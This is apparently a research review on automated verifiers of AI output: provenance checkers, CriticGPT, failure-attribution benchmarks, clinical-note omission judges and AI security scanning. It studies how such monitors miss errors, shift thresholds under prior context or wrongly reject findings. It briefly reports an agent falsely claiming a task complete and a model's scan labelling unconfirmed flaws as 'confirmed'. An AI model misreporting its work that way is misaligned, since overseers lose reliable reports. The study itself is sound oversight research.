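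Yang, Zhan Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, reached a similar conclusion with a program that flags numbers missing from an agent's logs. When every flag blocked a report, the program stopped two of nine sound projects. One paper had calculated a confidence interval from logged counts and explained how. The other described a result as 1.4598 percentage points "below" a baseline, while the log recorded −1.4598. An AI reviewer with access to the files approved both projects each time it read them. Yang and colleagues therefore advise passing such flags to a second reviewer instead of blocking the report. (They had originally labelled the first project defective, which shows how much the count depends on whether a derived number needs its own log entry.)

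Even a low false alarm rate per number can block many reports. In a later test on 18 sound reports, the program wrongly flagged only 2 of 289 numbers, but they were in different reports, so a rule that rejects any report with a flagged number would have blocked one report in nine.

A checker can also reject sound numbers because of its own bugs. Zhu and colleagues corrected their scoring program after reviewing some of Claude Opus 5.5's apparent failures. The share of Claude's claims that passed the check on what a number refers to rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers hadn't changed.

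A person can review uncertified numbers more easily if the record includes the reason each one failed. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose storing every claim with its evidence and a verdict such as supported, unsupported, contradicted or needing human review. They have not tested this design, but it would separate numbers with no clear source from numbers that the logs contradict.

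Other designs reject by default while the paper is still a draft. *Paper Pilot* (2026) presents a framework for writing papers with AI under human supervision, in which a claim without traceable support should fail the approval step. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a research system that rewrites unsupported claims to match the evidence, or deletes them. The rule does less harm at this stage because the writer can still supply a missing source, and a wrong rejection removes a sentence from the draft rather than damaging someone's reputation.

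*ScientistOne* also attaches a source to each factual claim before it writes the paper's prose, so its verifier doesn't have to infer where a number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly recommend that agents insert values directly from the result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to prevent most of the misattribution they found. A program could still insert the wrong entry, but a reader could see which entry it had used.

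## Criticism tied to a passage: OpenAI's CriticGPT and tests of locating errors

In 2024 OpenAI trained a language model, CriticGPT, to attach its criticisms to particular passages, as human code reviewers usually do. CriticGPT reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, then quotes one passage of the answer at a time and explains what is wrong there. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Python function that should open files only inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT quoted the line and warned that a similarly named directory would pass the check, as /safedir2 would.

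CriticGPT searches for errors and must quote the passage it criticizes. No verifier rejects its comments by default, so the study mainly shows how well a model can search under that requirement and how well people can sort the results.

### Planted bugs and forced quotations

For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, as DeepMind had done for GopherCite, and trained the critic to score well on it.

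When CriticGPT reviews an answer, a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search generates 28 critiques and picks one.

1. The program writes the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. It samples four versions.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program opens a new quotation at the end of each and samples four continuations. It does this for three rounds, which adds 24 critiques to the first four.
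4. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quotations

λ determines how much a critique gains from being longer. If one critique has two quotations and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five quotations and a score of 0.4, the longer one wins when λ is above 0.2. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quotations per critique. Longer critiques caught more of the real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Changing λ shifts this balance without retraining the critic. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

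### People, the model and the two together

The contractors who wrote critiques for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and other contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. People working alone, however, invented far fewer problems than the models did.

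In a third arrangement, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and added them less often, so they acted mainly as verifiers. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones. This suggests that the deletions removed many false findings and few true ones, although the added comments may have made up for some losses. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the model, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, reports that people preferred these joint critiques to those of an unaided person more than 60% of the time.

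OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers and its comments may have swayed the reader. OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

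All these results concern errors "that can be pointed out in one place". OpenAI deferred work on errors spread across many parts of an answer, and McAleese and colleagues note that they did not investigate bugs distributed over many lines. The answers were short, with no program longer than a single file. CriticGPT's catch rate therefore estimates recall on localised errors and can't be carried over to the long logs that agents now produce.

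### Naming the agent and naming the step

In an agent's log, the mistake that caused a failure may be far from the bad result. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test whether models can find that mistake. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent AI systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. At first they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

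When GPT-4o read a whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but did worse than random guessing at naming the right step. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, it named the right step in 14.2% of cases, the best result for steps, but the right agent in only 32%. Steps are harder to identify partly because a log has more steps than agents. Random guessing finds the agent 12% to 29% of the time and the step 4% to 19%, depending on the type of log.

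Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on Who&When logs. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
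| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages imply that there were only 28 long logs, so the ranking of the models means little. But accuracy was much lower for naming the right step than for naming the right agent. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 logs and the right step in 10.

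Specialised methods have narrowed the gap further. *BLADE* (2026) identifies the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time, averaged over five sets of logs, some with planted failures. Giving a model the whole log gets 52.0% of the steps right on the same sets. Long logs from real use can be much harder. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a judge on finding the error in 143 real logs of about 32 steps each. The judge came within two steps of the error in 18% of the logs and never found the exact step, though it was GPT-4o, now an old model.

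Models' internal activations may also contain more information about the faulty step than their answers reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe identified the faulty step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. However, only the probe learned from labelled logs. A probe on a model with half a billion parameters reached 37%, so some of the gain may come from learning what faulty steps usually look like.

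### Noticing a failure and locating it

Every log in Who&When records a failed run, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would notice that something was wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can both notice a failure and locate the mistake, using a mixture of failed and sound runs. Annotators had marked the first mistake in each failed run. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and cover 306 failed and 294 sound runs on software engineering tasks.

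| Judge | Failed runs flagged | First mistake located within three steps | First mistake located exactly | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 251 | 149 | 67 | 161 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 216 | 140 | 82 | 142 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 190 | 94 | 37 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 53 | 22 | 50 |

A verifier that accepted only reports naming the exact first mistake would keep 67 of the 251 failures that GPT-5.5 flagged, or about a quarter.

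Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it, citing detection F1 scores of up to 69.9% on software tasks and 88.2% on computer-use tasks. Those scores are only slightly above the 67.5% and 85.7% that a judge would get by flagging every run. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs but also 55% of the sound ones, so many of its correct flags reflect how often it flags runs rather than an ability to tell failed runs from sound ones.

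Physics problems give cleaner evidence that a model can notice an error without locating it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) had eight models check 237 step-by-step solutions, 107 of which contained an error. Without the reference answer, the models flagged 62% of the faulty solutions on average but named the right step in only 26%. They named an earlier step in about 15% and a later one in about 21%. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones, so it was noticing real errors.

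People also have trouble locating errors. In a pilot study for the same work, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. So models were probably sometimes marked wrong for naming a defensible step.

### Why demanding the step loses true findings

If the verifier rejects every report that names the wrong step, recall is the share of failures the judge flags multiplied by the share of those flags that name the right step. For GPT-5.5 on the software runs, this is 0.82 × 0.27, or 0.22. A judge that flagged every failure but located them no better would have a recall of 0.27.

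Early mistakes are especially easy to mislocate. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures of coding agents, had difficulty with them because the rest of the run builds on the mistake, with no visible change from correct to incorrect behaviour. It sometimes named the step where the effects were most evident instead of the step where the failure began. The step it named may still be excellent evidence that the run failed. In the "task 211" session, the database error disproved the agent's claim of completion but didn't show at which step the agent had forgotten the column.

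A verifier that only needs to confirm a failure can therefore ask for any passage that shows it, without requiring the cause. The benchmarks overstate what such a verifier would lose. They are a better guide for a pipeline that identifies what caused a failure or sends the named step to a repair program.

Some failures have no decisive step. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, the failure built up gradually, and their analyses of first mistakes exclude these runs. A rule that requires a decisive step must either reject these gradual failures or accept a step that the judge chose more or less arbitrarily.

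*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) measured something closer to an ordinary evidence requirement. The researchers planted faults in database pipelines, such as an outdated exchange rate that makes a revenue figure wrong without causing an error message. An AI agent had to find the faulty object, and its diagnosis counted as supported if it had inspected at least half of the items on a reference path of evidence. Seven commercial models found the right cause 48% of the time on average, and 18% of a typical model's correct diagnoses lacked the required support. Demanding this support would have removed roughly nine correct diagnoses from every hundred attempts. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, but others may have rested on valid evidence that the scoring program didn't recognise, since it accepts only one path for each fault.

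Training can recover some of these losses. When Kwok and colleagues used supported diagnoses to train a model, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct answers that were supported rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,904 labelled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, the success rate was 81.8% for a single attempt and 90.2% when Scout chose among several attempts at each task.

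A pipeline could also record the failure and its location as separate findings. It might report that a run failed, probably in steps 12 to 18, and a verifier could accept the failure without settling the location. For GPT-5.5, accepting locations within three steps either way raises the number of located failures from 67 to 149. Some of this gain is due to chance, because the software runs average 28 steps and a seven-step window covers a quarter of that.

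### How earlier context changes the verdict

A precise location doesn't show that a judge has checked the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of their models a false reference answer and told them it was correct. When the false answer matched a faulty solution's wrong conclusion, the rate at which the models flagged such solutions was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact error without a reference answer, but in 98 of them it passed the solution as sound when given the matching false answer.

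When the false reference answer contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions that the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step inside the reasoning rather than the conclusion. A rule that only required the models to name a step would have accepted these false reports. A separate verifier that judged the step without seeing the reference answer might have rejected them.

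A finished exchange about a different problem can change how readily a model reports errors. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three open-weight models that checked solutions to mathematical problems. Before the solution to be checked, they inserted an exchange in which the model had audited another solution and then corrected it. For comparison, they inserted an exchange of similar length in which the model only restated a problem. The request that followed was identical, character for character, in every condition.

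The audit and repair lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the restatement, for all three models and all five wordings of the request. The next table compares the audit and repair with no earlier exchange, using the main wording.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions flagged, no earlier exchange | 18.5% | 23.2% | 69.1% |
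| Fall after an audit and repair | 2.8 points | 3.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Faulty solutions flagged, no earlier exchange | 90.8% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Fall after an audit and repair | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |

Signal detection analysis showed a change in the threshold for flagging. The models flagged less readily in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the changes in discrimination remained significant. But the test for discrimination was only half as sensitive, and 13 of the 15 estimates showed a slight improvement, so a small gain is possible.

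To check whether flagging less was harmful, one of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's flags on solutions labelled sound, taken from the condition with no earlier exchange. Of these flags, 41 were wrong, 8 were defensible under a stricter reading, and 1 seemed to identify a real error that the benchmark's labels had missed. Flagging less was therefore mostly an improvement for this model. If half of the solutions are faulty, then by the table's figures flagging less is worthwhile unless missing a faulty solution is more than about two to nine times as bad as flagging a sound one, depending on the model.

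The benefit may not carry over to better verifiers. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models flagged only about 6% of the sound solutions even without an earlier audit and repair. Adding the audit and repair still made them flag less, but it did not clearly improve the average of their accuracy on sound and on faulty solutions. The effect isn't universal either, since one of two Gemma models flagged slightly more after the exchange. The researchers had excluded both Gemma models because instructions to be strict or lenient barely changed their flagging.

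A team that checks and repairs one item after another in a single conversation could see its false reports fall and wrongly conclude that the verifier had become more accurate. Starting each check in a fresh conversation avoids this problem. If the checks have to share a conversation, the team can mix in items it already knows to be sound or faulty and watch whether the verifier's flag rate for each kind changes.

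## Missing facts in clinical notes: when there is no text to quote

CriticGPT could quote the line it was criticising. When a doctor's note leaves out a patient's drug allergy, there is no line to quote, so a verifier that must quote the note rejects even an accurate report of the omission.

Omissions are common in notes written by AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a draft note. In three audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. A clinician is supposed to check and sign each note, but careful checking is hard to sustain across so many notes. The standard automated check is a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

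Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges notice omissions. Most of the judges didn't have to quote anything or reject by default, so the study tests judges in general rather than a quoting rule. It is still relevant to the rule because a verifier can't accept an omission that no judge has reported, and the method that helped most also produces something to quote.

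The researchers build commercial AI evaluation tools at Composo. They designed the pipeline they recommend, and one of the judges they compared it with comes from their production system. They released the benchmark, the prompts and the benchmark judgements, so outsiders can check the results. But the only doctor who reviewed the judges' output was the lead author.

### Making sure that a fact is missing

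The test needed notes that were certain to be missing a known fact. Two public collections pair practice consultations with notes by clinicians, but a strict audit by a language model found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 notes it examined, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts.

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing any note, and lists the facts that a complete note should contain. Each fact needs a supporting quotation of at most 25 words. Three more model calls look for unsupported facts, trivia and information from outside the transcript.
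2. A model corrects the clinician's note against the transcript and the list. The result is the clean note.
3. One model marks every place where the clean note states a chosen fact, and a model from another family checks the marks.
4. A program deletes those statements, and a model tidies the grammar where necessary.
5. Two models from different families check that the fact is gone, that nothing else went with it and that the note still reads naturally. A further call settles disagreements.

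On consultations the researchers had scripted themselves, the first step recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. The last step rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely. In 29 of them, some trace of the fact remained because clinical notes are repetitive. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202. The main results use 495 pairs, including 293 omissions. In 150 of these omissions, the copy retains no trace of the fact. In the rest, the researchers deliberately left a fragment of it (86 pairs) or a full restatement elsewhere in the note (57 pairs).

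The added and altered facts all come from an earlier version of the benchmark, as do some of the omissions. Using only the newly built omissions made the gap between the two kinds of error slightly wider, so the older material doesn't seem to have caused the gap.

### What the judges noticed

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. The paired score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the faulty note below its clean copy, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. In real use nobody has a clean copy, so they also gave the judge one note at a time and compared how often it flagged notes with an omission with how often it flagged clean notes.

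Eight designs used the same GPT model, which had no allowance for step-by-step reasoning. Their paired scores were 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best design flagged 8.3% of single notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

A Gemini judge running two of the same prompts showed a similar gap (0.95 and 0.96 against 0.55 and 0.68). But with one prompt it flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and less than 4% of the clean ones, far better than the GPT model. Gemini couldn't run with its reasoning switched off, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

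People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. But they were checking short messages without a source document, and Fox and colleagues ran no human comparison on their own notes, so the experiment doesn't show that people would beat a judge at this task.

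### Remedies that only changed how often the judge flagged

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to look for missing information. The table shows this and several other attempts. Its last column estimates discrimination using the equal-variance model from the earlier sections. An estimate of zero means the judge can't tell the two kinds of note apart.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Estimated discrimination (d′) |
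|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only whether the note's content is supported, yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.0 |
| Also checks for missing information, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.2 |
| The same, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| The same, asked eight times for a score out of ten | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Composo's judge, as shipped | 16.4% | 12.1% | 0.2 |
| Composo's judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | 0.5 |
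| A prompt written by an optimiser | 23.0% | 21.9% | 0.0 |

Asking about missing information made the judge flag four times as many faulty notes, but it also flagged nearly four times as many clean ones. Asking for a score instead of a verdict made it flag fewer of both. Both changes mostly affected how readily the judge flagged notes, rather than how well it distinguished faulty notes from clean ones.

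Composo's own judge is a partial exception. Its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line lowered detection to 13.1%, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6% without raising the false alarm rate. The judge still flagged one clean note in eight, more than the 10% that Fox and colleagues consider usable.

They also used GEPA, an optimiser that shows a language model the judge's mistakes, has it rewrite the prompt and keeps rewrites that score better. In the main trial, one rewrite gained 5.2 points on the paired score across the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 consultations the optimiser had never seen, the same rewrite scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt. The 5.2-point gain was well within what chance could produce, so a team without the second set could easily have adopted a prompt that didn't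 help.

The prompt in the table's last row came from an earlier trial. It tells the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The judge was not allowed to reason during that trial, so it could hardly have followed this instruction. When the researchers later let it reason, the same prompt became one of their two best methods.

### Why a gap is hard to see

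*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine. It gave language models a poem, a number sequence or a set of software changes, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and asked for the missing ones. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this almost perfectly, but the best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of only 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes.

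The researchers also inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines. On the poems, three models scored nearly 99.5% at finding inserted lines but only 30% to 74% at finding removed ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models would score. The gap persists in newer models, including the Gemini judge that read the clinical notes.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on their input. Each piece of text has a "key", a kind of label, and the model searches the keys and uses the text that matches best. Deleted text leaves no key in the copy, so there is nothing to match. When the researchers put a placeholder such as "missing line" at each gap, performance rose by 35.7% on average.

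The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. Placeholders also can't be used to check clinical notes, since anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

The missing line does have a key in the original document, though, so a model can look for each line of the original in the copy. Models allowed to reason may have been doing something like this, because they often wrote several times as much text as the document contained. Reasoning raised performance by only 7.9% for the two models tested with and without it.

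### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues' second method, a pipeline, makes the model work through the facts one at a time.

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge reads the note and marks each fact as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent.
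4. A further call looks again for the facts marked absent.
5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

To find out which part helps, the researchers compared three versions on 131 omissions from the consultations the optimiser hadn't seen. A judge that gave the whole note one score had a paired score of 0.57. Giving it the list of facts raised this to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which had to label each fact on a similar list "present" or "absent", reached 0.79. Most of the gain therefore comes from making the judge assess each fact separately.

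The pipeline also has to keep those answers separate. If it averages them, a missing allergy barely changes the total, because the note still records the other 37 or so facts. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

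The next table compares the pipeline with the optimiser's prompt, which lists and checks in a single call, and with the best of the eight ordinary designs. The real notes come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the same team's audit of three commercial scribes.

| | Ordinary judge | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark notes with an omission flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
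| Clean benchmark notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Estimated discrimination (d′) | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Real notes with a verified omission flagged | 29.9% | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Real notes with no verified error flagged | 9.8% | 22.4% | 44.2% |
| Estimated discrimination (d′) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

On the benchmark, the two new methods distinguish good notes from bad about equally well, but the single call flags notes more readily. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 notes have an omission. At the benchmark's rates, the pipeline would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag 23 clean notes, while the single call would catch 55 and wrongly flag 53. The single call is then the better choice if missing an omission is more than about 1.65 times as bad as a false flag. It also costs about a tenth as much, at $0.046 a note versus $0.45.

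But the pipeline's flags are quicker to check. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, grades its importance and can show the words in the transcript that establish it. The single call gives a score, and anything below ten is flagged. On the benchmark the researchers read only that score, so a clinician would have to compare the whole note with the transcript to find the problem. However, the pipeline is poor at catching added or altered content (0.66 on the paired score, against 0.98 for the single call), because an invented symptom doesn't remove any real fact from the note, so it needs a second judge to catch these errors.

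The benchmark may favour the pipeline, since both begin by listing facts from a transcript. Two checks give some evidence against this. A cruder fact-listing method with its own prompts did about as well on the paired score. The lead author also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which system gave which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. Neither check shows that outside clinicians would agree about which facts a note must contain.

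The single call is limited evidence that listing helps, because a plain prompt that asked for a score matched it on the paired score (0.67 for both) when given the same reasoning allowance. The researchers didn't test how well the plain prompt flags individual notes, so the gain may come largely from the reasoning.

All three methods flagged real notes far more often, whether or not the notes had a verified error. A real note can be incomplete in many places, and the notes without a verified error weren't necessarily complete, so the false alarm rates are upper limits. By this rough measure, the pipeline no longer beats the ordinary judge, which may have been reacting to other errors in the same notes. The pipeline usually flagged notes for the right reason. In 34 of the 45 notes it flagged that had a verified omission, a word comparison suggested that it named the same fact as the audit.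 After the researchers reset the single call's threshold for real notes, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others.

### Quoting the transcript instead of the note

Reporting an omission means claiming that somebody said something in the consultation and that the note doesn't record it. A quotation from the transcript can prove the first claim, but the verifier has to search the whole note to check the second.

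Invented content is the reverse of an omission, because it appears in the note but not in the transcript. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe in the audit recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A verifier can quote the name from the note, but it must search the whole transcript to confirm that nobody said it. Judges are good at catching such additions despite this absence, probably because the note shows them what to search for. For omissions, a list of facts from the transcript shows them what to search for in the note.

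A rule that accepts quotations only from the note therefore discards omissions for no good reason. It should accept a quotation from the transcript and require proof from whoever claims that the note contains the fact. In the pipeline's fourth step, the model can withdraw a reported omission only by copying the words in the note that record the fact, and a program checks that those words are there. If they aren't, the report stands. This reverses the usual default, much as GopherCite's developers proposed for claims that no quotation can prove.

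In one run, this step examined 299 reported absences and withdrew 79. All the quotations it relied on were genuine. The step made little difference for whole notes, where detection was 18.3% with it and 17.6% without it (using a threshold on average coverage). It also requires the verifier to see the full note. A verifier that received only the finding and its quotations, like the one that checked the coding agents' sessions, couldn't tell whether the fact was recorded elsewhere in the note.

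### A panel that rejected by default

The audit of commercial scribes comes closer to a full test of a quoting verifier. Three products wrote 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that it rated important enough to report. Two models then checked each proposed error against the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to refute it if they could defend doing so, and to reject it if they were uncertain or if its quotation didn't appear in the text. A third model settled disagreements.

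The panel accepted 618 of the reported findings, or 10.5%. It accepted 32.2% of the reported errors in doses and measurements, 24.6% of the reported fabrications and 6.1% of the reported omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the accepted findings, far below their share in the human audits.

The quoting rule probably wasn't the main reason the panel rejected omissions, since the models could see the transcript as well as the note. GPT-5.5, the more lenient of the panel's two main models, later reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions, so it was partly checking its own votes. It attributed 26 of the rejections to the missing fact being unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note. It judged only three to be real omissions wrongly rejected, and the lead author disagreed about all three. The panel accepted 15.3% of the omissions it rated highly important, almost the same as for highly important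 findings of every kind (15.7%).

Default rejection may still have removed many true findings. The lead author and an independent clinician each judged a mixture of accepted and rejected findings without knowing which were which. They upheld 32 of the 33 accepted findings, but also judged all 13 rejected ones genuine. Those 13 came from 1,697 findings that the panel had rejected despite rating them highly important. The two clinicians endorsed 45 of the 46 findings they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with any reported error.

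To measure the effect of the instruction, Fox and colleagues gave the stricter of the two models 1,295 of the same proposals and asked it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It accepted 79.0%, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. Based on the published shares, we can estimate that its acceptance rate rose from about 7% to 72% for omissions and from about 11% to 82% for everything else. The strict instruction therefore removed most findings of both kinds, and a somewhat larger share of omissions. The two instructions differed in their default, their grounds for rejection and the question the model had to answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the default.

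### A fact that survives elsewhere in the note

Both new methods fail when a note is missing its main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. For one type of benchmark note, the researchers deleted an abnormal finding from the examination section, which then read as normal, but the doctor's conclusions still mentioned the finding. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this type. The single call flagged four (7.0%), about the same rate as for clean notes.

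A stricter quoting rule would make this worse. The verifier can accurately quote the surviving sentence, which seems to disprove the omission, so it has good grounds to reject the report. The audit's panel apparently rejected some omissions this way. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed 10 of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. That share is uncertain, because an earlier review of 15 rejections found no such cases.

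Whether these notes are faulty depends on how people use them. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this type in the full benchmark, the surviving statement is under a different heading. A doctor who checks only the allergy list before prescribing could miss an allergy that appears in the history. But in 37 of the 61, the fact is still in the assessment and plan, where someone who reads the whole note can find it. Failing to flag such a case usually does less harm than failing to flag a fact that is missing from the entire note.

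Fox and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, checking each section of the note separately. The list could record the section where each important fact belongs, and the verifier could withdraw a reported omission only if it quoted the fact from that section. If the quotation came from elsewhere in the note, the fact would be reported as misplaced instead of missing, and a clinician could correct this by moving a sentence.

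## Security flaws in software: what the confirmation step removes

A program's maintainers have to take every report of a security flaw seriously, because a real flaw could put all their users at risk. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this burden on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that Stenberg maintains. Junk reports became so common that the project closed its reward scheme on 1 February 2026. Reports have been much better since March, and almost all of them now involve AI. But only 15–16% describe a real vulnerability, and reports arrive about twice as often as in 2025.

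The tool that finds a flaw can't be relied on to confirm it. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code with Mythos, an Anthropic model. The scan's report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to SecurityWeek, human reviewers confirmed only one. Of the other four, three were issues that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. A verifier that could quote only the code might have accepted those three issues, because the reasons to reject them were in the documentation.

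### OpenAnt: 376 findings, 190 kept, 144 reproduced

In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) present an open-source tool that checks its findings twice. They ran it on eight projects, including WordPress and the cryptographic library OpenSSL, and a model flagged 376 possible flaws. The same model then acted as the verifier, rereading the code as an outside attacker with only a web browser and no administrator's password. It had to consider several approaches before ruling a flaw out, and to reject any flaw that could harm only the attacker. It kept 190 findings. Another model then wrote a test for each of these and ran it in an isolated container. The tests reproduced 144 of the 190.

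The tests therefore put precision among the kept findings at 76% or more. They give no information about recall, because nobody tested the 186 rejected findings. Suppose that only the 144 reproduced findings are true among those kept. If 5% of the rejected findings were also true, the verifier kept 94% of the true ones. If 40% were true, it kept 66%. The published results would be the same in both cases. (The verifier also reread code that the first pass had called safe. If any of the 190 came from there, it rejected more than 186.)

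Korda and Evron list the usual grounds for rejection, such as a login that blocks the attacker or code that cleans the input, but don't report how often those grounds were correct. The verifier rejected 25 of 28 findings in OpenSSL, compared with 44 of 129 in Flowise, a platform for building AI workflows. OpenSSL is a mature library and probably has fewer real flaws. But assuming that an attacker is limited to a browser also suits a web platform better than a library used by many other kinds of program.

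A failed test is weak evidence against a finding. Of the 46 findings that the tests didn't reproduce, 24 had inconclusive results and 8 had tests that never ran properly. Only the other 14 had a working test that either didn't show the flaw or met a defence that blocked it. Because a model builds the test environment, a test could also confirm a flaw that the real program doesn't have, so even the 76% isn't a strict minimum.

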